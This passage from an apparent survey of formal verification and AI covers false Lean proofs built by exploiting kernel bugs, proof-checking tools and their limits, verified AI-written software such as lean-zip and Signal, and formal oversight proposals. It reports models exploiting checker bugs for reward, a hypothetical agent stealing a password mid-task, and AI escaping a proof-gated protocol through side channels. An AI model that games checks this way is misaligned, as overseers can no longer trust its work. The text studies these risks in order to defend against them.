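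The developers also keep false proofs as tests, so that an old bug cannot return unnoticed. Other people can run such tests on their own kernels, and a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, compares kernels on a shared collection of tests. Tests catch known mistakes and similar ones. To catch others, the official kernel now checks some of its own intermediate results. Breitner has also written a tool that translates complicated data types into simpler ones, which are easier to check. The tool rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the stored-comparison error.

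A more ambitious remedy is to prove that a kernel cannot accept a false proof. Carneiro has proved parts of Lean4Lean correct and found a soundness bug in the process. By November 2026, two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, had complete soundness proofs. These proofs assume that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The checkers may also depend on the compiler and hardware used to run them, but they address the most worrying possibility, that every ordinary kernel shares an undiscovered mistake.

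The largest test of these tools was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Nobody could therefore rely on his understanding of all 17 million lines. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts these questions.

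The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four within about a day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their joint statement:

- **Right statement.** Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had reviewed.
- **Compiles.** Dozens of people built the code, and they all obtained the same exported proof.
- **Proves that statement.** Comparator and a separate tool in con-leche both found that the theorem matched Mathlib's.
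- **No flaw exploited.** Several kernels accepted the export, including con-leche and con-ron.

The checks were surprisingly quick for a proof of this size. Nanoda took 28 minutes with 80 parallel threads, according to Xataka. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the results. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that by November 22 Lean4Lean had accepted all 175,187 modules, while the official kernel was still replaying the full export. The joint statement had already listed the official kernel as accepting the proof, so the log may refer to a separate run. Either way, the result did not depend on any single kernel, and Sutherland put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero".

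A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that an accompanying paper is correct. De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the community had checked the Navier–Stokes Lean proof with checkers they built themselves. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and OpenAI's paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The checks support only the Lean proof, so a mathematician who builds on a step in the paper cannot assume that a computer has verified it.

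### A bet on whether experts would notice

After the summer's bugs, two specialists bet $256 on whether a false AI proof will fool the experts for a while. One works in security and formal methods, and the other writes and reviews Lean programs for the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library. The security specialist wins if all of the following happen within a year:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
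- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on the community's forum.
- They or others eventually discover that it is flawed, but only after at least 48 hours. The flaw may be a subtly wrong statement or an exploited bug.

The loser will give the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

The security specialist expects AI companies to train models heavily against Lean because its verdicts are a convenient reward, and expects that training to produce models that cheat. The specialist notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their Lean bugs in a deliberate search or while trying to earn reward. Computer security also has a long history of unanticipated attacks, including some that exploit the physics of memory chips. People are bad at spotting malicious code by reading it.

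The Lean programmer agrees that more bugs will turn up and that models will exploit them, but doubts that the resulting proofs would survive close inspection. Comparator exports a harmless file that experts can examine in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel often looks wrong when examined differently. For example, if someone writes the faulty data type from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. The programmer worries most about a small trick inside an enormous proof, since models can write 100 million lines, and admits paying less attention to subtly wrong statements.

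The security specialist would not have won the bet with the Collatz disproof, and concedes that anyone who reviewed it could see the cheat. The bug report came three days after the disproof was published, but someone spent that time isolating and reporting the bug, so the delay is weak evidence of how long the proof fooled anyone.

Neither side had won by early December 2026, and the deadline falls in the second half of 2027. The Riemann proof is the kind of large, important result that could decide the bet, but it passed checks that went far beyond comparator. The Lean programmer is favored if people routinely run verified checkers on major results, because a false proof that relies on a kernel bug should then fail within hours, however well the bug is hidden.

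The security specialist is more likely to win with a wrong statement, because no kernel can detect one. For example, h1 disproved a misstated Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture. This risk is fairly low for a famous conjecture whose definition has been in Mathlib for years, and much higher for a new result that needs pages of new definitions.

### How much checking to do

Anyone who plans to rely on an AI proof without reading it should check it with comparator, even if little money is involved. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI proofs as malicious, and comparator is the only one of the reference's four checks designed for a malicious author. However, the reference reserves comparator for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes.

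| Stakes | What to do before accepting the proof |
|---|---|
| Low: exploratory work, or a proof from a trusted colleague | Build the project without errors or warnings. List the axioms of the final theorem and accept only the standard three. |
| Medium: an AI proof that other work will build on | Write the statement yourself or take it from a trusted library. Run comparator with nanoda switched on, on a machine that holds nothing valuable, before building the author's file in any other way. Use the latest version of each tool. |
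| High: a major theorem, a large prize or critical software | Do all of the above. Have experts review the statement and every new definition it uses. Ask several people to build the proof separately and compare their exports. Run more kernels, including one with a proof of soundness. Keep the export and check it again after every soundness fix. |

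## How to use proofs to approve software written by AI

A checked proof shows that a program meets its specification. AI can do most of the work on the proof, but the people approving the program still have to decide whether the specification is strong enough and whether the proof's assumptions hold where the program will run.

### The approval workflow

Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, describes a workflow from Amazon Web Services (AWS), where Pant leads formal verification teams. With one step added at the end, it runs as follows:

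1. People decide what the software must do. They write the formal specification themselves or have an AI translate their requirements.
2. Someone reads the specification and tries it on concrete inputs, before the AI writes any code.
3. The AI writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A checker accepts or rejects the proof. If it rejects the proof, the AI tries again.
5. People review the proof's assumptions and approve only the version of the software that the proof covers.

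In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the reason for the last step. A proof is useful to an outsider, such as a regulator, only if the outsider has good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

Steps 2 and 5 can involve a lot of reading. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalize a research paper, and reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The team still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. Claude helped by laying out the Lean statements beside the English ones.

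People often have to help with step 3 too. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step process in which a person reviews what the AI will prove and gives it strategic direction. The process worked on more than thirty algorithms, including a difficult test of whether a network stays connected after losing any two nodes. Human help mattered most when the AI needed to change its approach.

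### What the safety proposals would prove

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious use of proofs than this workflow. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, summarizes the proposal's three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would prove that an AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. If the AI ran a power grid, for example, the world model would describe how generators and power lines behave, and the specification might limit the risk of a blackout. The proof would then be a claim about events in the physical world, which is much bigger than a claim that a program returns the right number.

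The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, adopted a similar aim in its Safeguarded AI program. The program's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees.

In the second version of the plan, from May 2026, program director Ammann explains that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized models to building verification tools because general AI models had improved faster than expected. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

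The new program would still prove more than ordinary software correctness. Its specifications can include probabilities, such as a limit on how likely harm is compared with doing nothing. One way to write such a limit is

P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + δ

where δ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. A proof can establish the inequality within a model, but people have to choose δ and decide what counts as harm. Ammann treats these choices as a social problem as well as a technical one, because they affect people who had no part in writing the specification.

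Scalable formal oversight means using formal methods to audit the work of AI systems that may not share human aims. Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term, according to *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. A proof would establish only that the AI's code has the safety properties people specified. An auditor wouldn't need to know anything about the model or its training.

The essay acknowledges weaknesses in this plan. The code could be dangerous in a way the specification doesn't rule out, or the AI could exploit a bug in the verifier. The AI might also persuade a person to do something harmful, which no check on the code would prevent. The essay argues that specifications have to become easier to write before the rest of the plan can work.

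### Proving the software and proving the AI

All of these plans are easier to apply to software that an AI writes than to the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools to analyze usefully. Treating its rounded numbers as exact would simplify the problem, but the conclusions might not apply to the real model. A proof also needs a specification. The one for `Find` takes three lines, but nobody knows how to write one for a model that answers any question a user asks.

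Proofs about small neural networks in well-understood settings are more realistic. Ammann's program plans to use certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system approaches its target. Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance *x* from its target at every step, and let V(*x*) = *x*². Then

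V(*x*/2) = *x*²/4 < *x*² whenever *x* ≠ 0

so the machine keeps getting closer. For a complicated controller, an AI can train a second neural network to serve as V, and a checker only has to confirm the inequality. The result still depends on the model of the machine. If a worn part means that the distance no longer halves, the proof doesn't apply.

Engineers can also avoid proving anything about the network. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, where the proof covers all three together. If the monitor reliably blocks unsafe actions and the backup can always take over safely, the proof can hold whatever the main controller proposes.

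A proof that an AI's code is correct doesn't depend on the AI's motives, but it also isn't evidence of what they are. An agent could deliver a correct compression library and, while working on it, copy a password from the computer it was using. Approving the library is therefore separate from deciding what the agent should have access to.

### What verified software has delivered and cost

The seL4 microkernel shows both the benefits of proofs written by hand and the effort they require. Kleppmann calculates that its 20 person-years of work come to about half a person-day per line of C. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later funded tests of seL4 and other verified components in real systems, including a piloted helicopter. Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attack by security testers. But the version of seL4 for multiple processor cores remains unverified, according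 to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, because researchers lack good methods for reasoning about processes that run at the same time.

AWS chose an approach that takes less work for Cedar. It tests the Rust version, which customers run, against a Lean model. In the model, for example, Cedar must deny a request if any policy forbids it, even if another permits it. Pant reports that AWS runs about 100 million random tests on both versions every night and releases nothing until the two agree.

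This many tests can find very rare disagreements. If the two versions differed on one test input in a billion, one night of testing would miss it about 90% of the time, but a month would miss it only about 5% of the time. The tests are much less useful against a disagreement that the random generator almost never triggers. A proof about the Rust code would cover such disagreements too.

In 2026, AI agents began to produce proofs for substantial software. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a five-day project by an author who had never used a language model for this kind of work. The author gave Claude Code 114 prompts, about one for every half hour it was active. When the proof stalled on programs that run forever, the author had the model produce a counterexample and go through the cases one by one.

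In *APAS-VERUS*, Milnes (2026) used AI to write Rust code for all 121 algorithm variants in a textbook, 81 of them parallel, and verified the code in Verus. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. The original proof took six person-years, but the agents could follow that proof instead of inventing one.

The largest of these projects was on software written by people. In November, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents first defined in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory and operating system behave. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol and 5.3 million lines to show that the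 compiled program follows it.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people worked on the specifications with AI models, and that experts reviewed every one. To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. The agents proved that both versions were insecure, so the specifications were strong enough to rule out at least those bugs. The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications, and concluded that deciding what to prove is the hard part once proofs become easy to produce.

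| Project | Size | Time or expense |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, proved by hand | 8,700 lines of C | 20 person-years |
| Compiler proof with Claude Code | 6,538 tool calls by the model | 5 days and 114 prompts |
| lean-zip, a compression library | 32,000 lines of proof | About a week |
| CompCert moved to Lean | A complete C compiler | 6 weeks |
| Security software in Ada/SPARK | 77,700 lines of code | Supervision 20–40 times cheaper than verifying by hand |
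| Signal's protocol code | 6.5 million lines of Lean | 4 weeks |

The Ada/SPARK figures come from *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026), which reviews a project by Tobias Philipp. A coding agent wrote all the software and the prover confirmed 49,280 proof obligations, but the proofs missed several critical defects.

Prices are hard to find. Google declined to say what the Signal project cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). Inc. Russia's *Новости* reports that a different AI tool completed another Signal verification project in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months.

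*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost of proving code at a few dollars per line of Rust, with wide variation. De Moura (2026) recounts in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Anthropic's agents wrote an unverified C compiler of 100,000 lines for under $20,000, or less than 20 cents per line. Proving code therefore probably still costs at least ten times as much as having AI write it.

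*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives a higher estimate for seL4, $0.9 million to $1.8 million. It multiplies the kernel's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by $12.60, the average cost per problem for one Lean prover. The lower figure is about $100 per line of C. The estimate assumes that a typical seL4 proof goal is as hard as a typical benchmark problem, but many are probably much easier.

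### The lean-zip case

zlib is a compression library in C that a huge number of programs use. Kim Morrison, an engineer with Lean's developers, had Claude recreate it in Lean with little human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original:

```
for all data and every compression level:
  if data is smaller than 1 GiB,
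  then decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok data
```

The size limit was not part of the original requirement. According to de Moura, Claude chose it because it made the proof easier to finish. By June, slides from Lean showed a version of the theorem in which the user sets the limit.

The theorem is also weaker than it looks. Consider two functions that do nothing:

```
compress(data, level) = data
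decompress(data)      = ok data
```

They satisfy the theorem but don't compress anything, and no other program could read their output as a zlib file. lean-zip is much better, since it passed zlib's tests and has further proofs about the compression format. But anyone who approved it based on this theorem alone would not have checked that it compresses data, which is the main purpose of a compression library.

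In April 2026, a programmer tried to break lean-zip and described the attempt in kirancodes, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation, then asked a Claude agent to look for bugs. The agent didn't know that anyone had verified the code, so it had no reason to give up early. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on known attacks against zlib.

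After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two bugs.

The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime asked for 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If a file claimed that *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum was too large to store and wrapped around:

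24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which a 64-bit computer stores as 23

The program then had 23 bytes of memory but could read far more data into it. Attackers can use this kind of overflow to corrupt a program's memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow, and the flaw affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Claude had proved nothing about this part. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the stated size with the real file first.

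Both bugs were therefore outside what the proofs covered. Similarly, when the CSmith project tested CompCert in 2011, it found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations.

The proofs don't fully explain lean-zip's impressive lack of memory errors, because Lean prevents many such errors even in programs that nobody has proved correct. The main theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, not malicious files supplied by strangers. Running the same fuzzers on an unproved compression library written in Lean would help separate the effect of the proofs from that of the language.

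### What a proof leaves out

lean-zip's two bugs came from the runtime and from a requirement that nobody had stated. Other gaps are just as important:

| Outside the usual proof | What can go wrong | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The memory allocator makes an arithmetic error | Fuzz the finished program, including its runtime |
| Compiler | It turns correct source code into an incorrect program | Prove the compiled program, or use a verified compiler |
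| Hardware | A fault changes a value in memory | Add error correction and backup systems |
| Side channels | The program's running time reveals a secret | Prove that running time does not depend on secrets |
| Unstated requirements | A tiny file uses up all the memory | Have someone attack the program without seeing its specification |

Side channels are easy to overlook because the program's answers are all correct. Suppose a program checks a 16-byte secret code one byte at a time and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the second byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, whereas blind guessing could take 256¹⁶. A proof that the program accepts only the right code would not rule out this attack. De Moura argues that proofs can also cover timing, but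 only if the specification requires it and the formal model represents timing.

Extending a proof to one layer usually means making assumptions about the next. DeepMind's researchers verified Signal's compiled program, so they didn't have to trust the compiler, but they did have to trust their description of the processor. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions, and on assumptions about the low-level cryptography. Those lines make up only 0.4% of the Lean code, but they are three times as long as seL4 itself.

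The Signal proof also doesn't cover the whole app. Tom's Hardware points out that it probably wouldn't reveal extra code that copied a user's messages before the app encrypted them.

### Objections to relying on proofs

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. Guaranteed Safe AI, in this view, requires developers to show that their world model is accurate, which may be no easier than showing that an AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

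Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, for example, propose that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. Biologists do not understand all of the DNA in the human body, let alone every sequence that someone might design, so nobody can write the specification of "safe for people" that a proof would need.

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* concedes that people may want guarantees about tasks unrelated to code, where formal methods may not help, and cites Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Even some ordinary software is hard to specify. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* gives the example of social media services, for which "correct" has no clear meaning.

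Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the idea that verified software could replace general AI. Ordinary programs are unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so developers would keep using machine learning for those. One answer, suggested in *Provably Safe AI*, is that AI systems may be able to turn more of what they know into provably safe code as they become more intelligent, but this is still a conjecture.

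Cost is a more practical problem. Kleppmann acknowledged in 2025 that for most systems, bugs were cheaper than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear many of the consequences. Testing can also find problems that proofs miss. Inc. Russia reported that the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code.

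Supporters of verification can answer some of these objections by limiting proofs to small, critical components, which rarely need a model of the whole world. A proof about a compression library, for example, needs a description of the file format but not a model of human biology. ARIA has moved its program in this direction by starting with cybersecurity. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favors using AI to build verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other safety work.

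They can also treat proof as one defense among several. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* calls testing and auditing essential even for code that has proofs. Proofs can also find bugs that other methods miss. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in a blockchain that the company found through formal verification after Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked them.

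AI has made proofs much cheaper, but this only partly answers the objection that formal verification costs too much, because experts must still decide what to prove. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that automating specifications with AI may give developers a false sense of security. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired, as Infobae reports, that the team did not want AI to produce both the goals and the proofs without human control.

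These objections are convincing when applied to any plan to prove that a general AI system will have only good effects on the world. They apply much less to proving that an encryption library follows its specification, because the Signal project has largely done that.

### Which components merit proof

A proof is worth paying for when the harm it is likely to prevent, beyond what testing would prevent, exceeds the cost of the specification, the proof and its upkeep. Suppose a library has 5,000 lines, the proof costs $5 per line, and an expert's work on the specification costs $35,000, for a total of $60,000. If testing leaves a 1% chance each year of a bug that would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A proof that halved that risk would pay for itself in a little over a year, not counting maintenance.

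Real estimates will be less precise, but a few characteristics make a component a better candidate:

| | Good candidate | Poor candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of a bug | Exposes the messages of millions of users | Puts a button in the wrong place |
| Specification | Short, and experts agree on it | Depends on taste or on how people will react |
| Boundaries | Communicates with other code in a few well-defined ways | Shares data with every part of a large system |
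| Inputs | Come from strangers who may be hostile | Come only from trusted software |
| Rate of change | Follows a stable standard | Changes every week |
| Adoption | Can replace existing code directly | Requires users to rewrite their own programs |

Size matters because the cost of a proof may grow faster than the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses seL4 to estimate that effort grows with the square of a program's length:

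effort ≈ 20 person-years × (lines of code / 10,000)²

By this rule, 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years by hand, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. Ten separate components of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years by hand, as long as they interacted in simple ways. The rule is based on very little data, and the essay's prediction that AI would speed up the work by 3 to 10 times now looks too low. The case for dividing a program into small parts is better supported than the exact numbers.

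Maintaining proofs can take a lot of work even if the code never changes. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old proof that the latest version of the prover could not complete, although the code was still correct. Ochem estimated that repairing it by hand would take several days and gave the job to an AI agent instead. A team should therefore plan to rerun its proofs after every update to the code or the tools.

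A proof also achieves little if nobody uses the software. Researchers worked for ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but most developers kept using OpenSSL because switching would have meant rewriting their applications. It is often better to verify a component that people already depend on, as DeepMind did with Signal. The essay on cyber resilience suggests several others, including zlib, the database SQLite, and Firecracker, which keeps AWS customers' programs separate from one another.

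For a large application, a team can start by proving the parts that handle secrets, permissions or untrusted files. In lean-zip, that would have meant proving the archive parser as well as the compression code, since the parser is the first part to read a malicious file.

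## Whether better verifiers can serve oversight without raising capability

An engineer who wants to approve a program written by AI runs a verifier on it once. A developer can run the same verifier thousands of times, either to pick a good program from many attempts or to train the model that writes them:

```
approve    accept the program if check(program) passes

search     repeat: the model writes a new program
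           until check(program) passes

train      repeat: the model writes a group of programs, and an update
           makes those that pass check(program) more likely
```

Searching through a model's attempts for one that passes a verifier makes the model more useful without changing it. If a model writes an acceptable program 5% of the time, 60 independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Without an automatic check, someone would have to read the attempts to find it. Training with the verifier as a reward builds the improvement into the model's weights, so it lasts even when nobody runs the check. Improving a verifier to make AI easier to oversee may therefore also make the AI more capable.

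Attackers can use formal verifiers too. When a proof fails because the code has a bug, the failure can help an attacker find the bug as easily as it helps an engineer.

### Four kinds of improvement

"Better verification" covers four kinds of work, which differ in how much they help oversight and how much they help capability. The ratings in this table are judgments, since nobody has measured these effects side by side.

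| Improvement | Value for oversight | Value for capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sounder checkers | High for proofs from untrusted authors, none against a weak specification | Low: training wastes less reward on false proofs |
| Specification tools | Highest: people can see what they are approving | Low to moderate: clear specifications also make good instructions and training tasks |
| Proof-writing models | High but indirect: proofs become cheap enough to demand | High: the same models can write and debug code |
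| Training environments | Indirect: they help only through the models they train | High: this is their purpose |

A sounder checker mainly protects people who receive proofs from strangers, but it helps training too. Under a stricter check, the model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* produced more genuine proofs and fewer false ones. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared correct and incorrect solutions as training data for ordinary code and found that the correct ones produced better models. It also found that requiring a perfect test score could do harm by discarding useful solutions. A good checker therefore helps make a model more capable, although making the checker stricter doesn't always help.

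Specification tools help oversight most because they support the work that people can't delegate. In Miranda's division of labor, that work is checking the question, while the verifier checks the answer. But *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* notes that coding agents also work better with a specification or planning language, and that teams of agents need one to coordinate. Tools that help people state exactly what a program should do therefore also help agents build it.

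The other two kinds of work contribute more directly to capability. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), a theoretical paper about what makes provers succeed, says in its impact statement that its analysis could also be used to improve AI agents in other fields.

A single product can belong to several rows of the table. The British funding agency ARIA planned an open-source toolkit for experts to write specifications. According to an April 2025 call for proposals from the program that Ammann now directs, the toolkit would also include an interface for training loops, with counterexamples and informative error messages for failed attempts. This feedback helps a person correct a specification, and a developer also needs it to give a model partial credit.

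### The dispute over whether to do this work

In early 2026, a reader of *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* asked its author whether this research might make possibly misaligned agents better at coding, and so better at getting things done in general.

The author shared the concern but expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years anyway, and thought it unclear whether AI would be any good at formal methods by then. The author argued that pushing for formal methods would at least preserve some chance of using them for control, but added that this reasoning might be "disastrously wrong".

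Proof-writing has not lagged as feared. By late 2026, AI agents had proved security properties of Signal's code, and Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. This weakens the case for deliberately speeding up proof-writing. It also weakens the worry that any one research project will raise capability, since a single project probably adds little to what the large AI companies are already doing.

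The 2025 essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* makes a more optimistic bet that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it can cause a catastrophe. The essay describes a protocol in which an AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification set by human overseers. The overseers would want the AI to be good at proving, because otherwise it could do no useful work. The essay doesn't claim that the protocol would contain a superintelligent AI, which could probably escape through a side channel. It recommends proofs as one layer of defense, especially for hardening infrastructure that an escaped AI might attack.

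The two specialists who bet on whether a false Lean proof would fool the experts agree that AI companies should train models to verify software, because several safety proposals depend on that ability. But they want the companies to be careful how they do it. A model that has learned to get past both Lean's kernel and the company's monitoring has had a lot of practice at deception and could probably fool many people too.

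Funders have tended to favor more capability. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that funders consider a high-risk effort to drastically improve AI's verification abilities, which might make it possible to verify projects of more than a million lines. It also asks for more benchmarks for writing specifications and proofs. Developers can turn a benchmark with an automatic checker into a training environment with little work.

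ARIA has openly welcomed the overlap between oversight and capability. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI program, says that AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train on and that the program's open-source toolkit could supply them. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", since models that are better at proving things with the toolkit would make it more valuable. The argument is good if the main obstacle to oversight is a shortage of proofs, but weaker if it is deciding what to prove, since better provers do not solve that problem.

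In *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, which appears to date from 2024, the nonprofit Atlas Computing proposed that instead of building ever more capable general models, developers build AI systems that produce specifications, programs and proofs. It hoped that the results, if cheap and easy to use, would draw research money away from riskier kinds of AI.

So far, general models have taken over much of the work of specialized provers. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) connected Claude Code, a general coding agent, to a set of Lean tools. Using Claude Opus 4.5 with no further training, the system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition.

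This dispute depends partly on whether training on proofs makes a model better at other work. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* reports that most companies building AI for mathematics believe it does, and that they expect to solve mathematics first and then move on to writing secure software. The essay expresses less confidence that skill at Olympiad problems will carry over quickly enough.

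### The patch experiment

Ma and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to everyday programming. The model had to fix the Python project itself, in addition to writing the small verified program that SWE-Proof normally requires. It received the issue report and a command line inside the project, and had up to 24 turns to submit a verified program and a patch.

The reward had two halves. The first was the usual score for the verified program, worth up to 3 points. The second came from the project's own tests, which the model could not see:

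patch score = share of failing tests fixed − share of passing tests broken + 3 if the patch fixes all of the former and breaks none of the latter

If an issue has four failing tests and 50 passing ones, a patch that fixes three and breaks one scores 3/4 − 1/50 = 0.73. A perfect patch scores 4, so the tests could contribute more to the reward than the proof could. Ma and colleagues chose this large bonus because the model could already verify most of the programs, and they wanted the patches to have enough influence on the training.

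They ran the experiment once with the frozen proof specialist, which rewrites the proof annotations in the verified program, and once without it. They tested the model on 109 held-out issues every five steps. Their headline result is that the share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Converted into numbers of issues, the two runs went as follows:

| Issues resolved, out of 109 | Start | Best test | Last test (step 35) |
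|---|---|---|---|
| With the proof specialist | 65 | 79 | 79 |
| Without the proof specialist | 68 | 75 | 69 |

The upward trend with the specialist is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Without the specialist, the trend was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.67), and the model ended one issue ahead of where it started.

Ma and colleagues take the first run as a sign that the model's ability to prove the required behavior and its ability to fix the project improve together. But the model also earned reward for passing the project's tests, and that alone could explain the improvement. A run that rewarded only passing the tests would help separate the two explanations. The second run doesn't settle the question either, because it used the same test reward and the model hardly improved.

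It is also unclear why the specialist would matter, since it never works on the patch. The two runs started from different checkpoints, and each test result has a standard error of about four points. The runs' best results were only four issues apart. It would take several repeated runs to show that the specialist caused the difference.

The experiment has a more basic limitation for the dual-use question, because both runs began with a model that Ma and colleagues had already trained to write verified code. The starting scores therefore include any benefit of that training. Measuring spillover would require testing the model on the same issues before and after its verification training, without rewarding patches at any stage.

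### Other evidence of spillover

Ma et al. and Wilf et al. both found that training against a verifier clearly improved performance with other verifiers and on other verified-code benchmarks, but neither result shows that the models became better at ordinary programming.

The most direct evidence that training on formal languages helps with other tasks comes from supervised training. In *From Informal to Formal*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected about 14,000 training examples in five formal languages, including Lean and Dafny, and used them to fine-tune models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report that the models also improved at mathematics, reasoning and coding. To check whether any extra fine-tuning would have helped, they included two general instruction datasets for comparison. However, the models learned by imitating existing proofs and were never trained on a verifier's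 reward.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) estimated how much individual training examples contributed to a model's correct answers. Mathematics problems with variables and symbolic notation helped with coding more than conversational word problems did. This makes some spillover from formal proofs plausible, but the data consisted of ordinary mathematics problems rather than formal proofs.

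Two projects used reinforcement learning on logic problems that a program can check. *SATURN* (2025) used Boolean satisfiability problems, in which a model must find true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. The training raised average scores on mathematics, science and programming tests by 4.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. *SAT-RL* (2026) trained a newer 9-billion-parameter model, which became much better at other kinds of logic puzzle but got only four more answers right out of 240 on a mathematics competition. It had little room to improve there, because it got 208 right before the training.

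Narrow training can also destroy general skills. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined Goedel-Prover-V2, a general model that its developers had trained further on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Before this training, the model called software tools correctly 89.4% of the time, but afterwards it almost never did.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
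|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems (*SAT-RL*) | Other logic puzzles | 33.9% | 59.9% |
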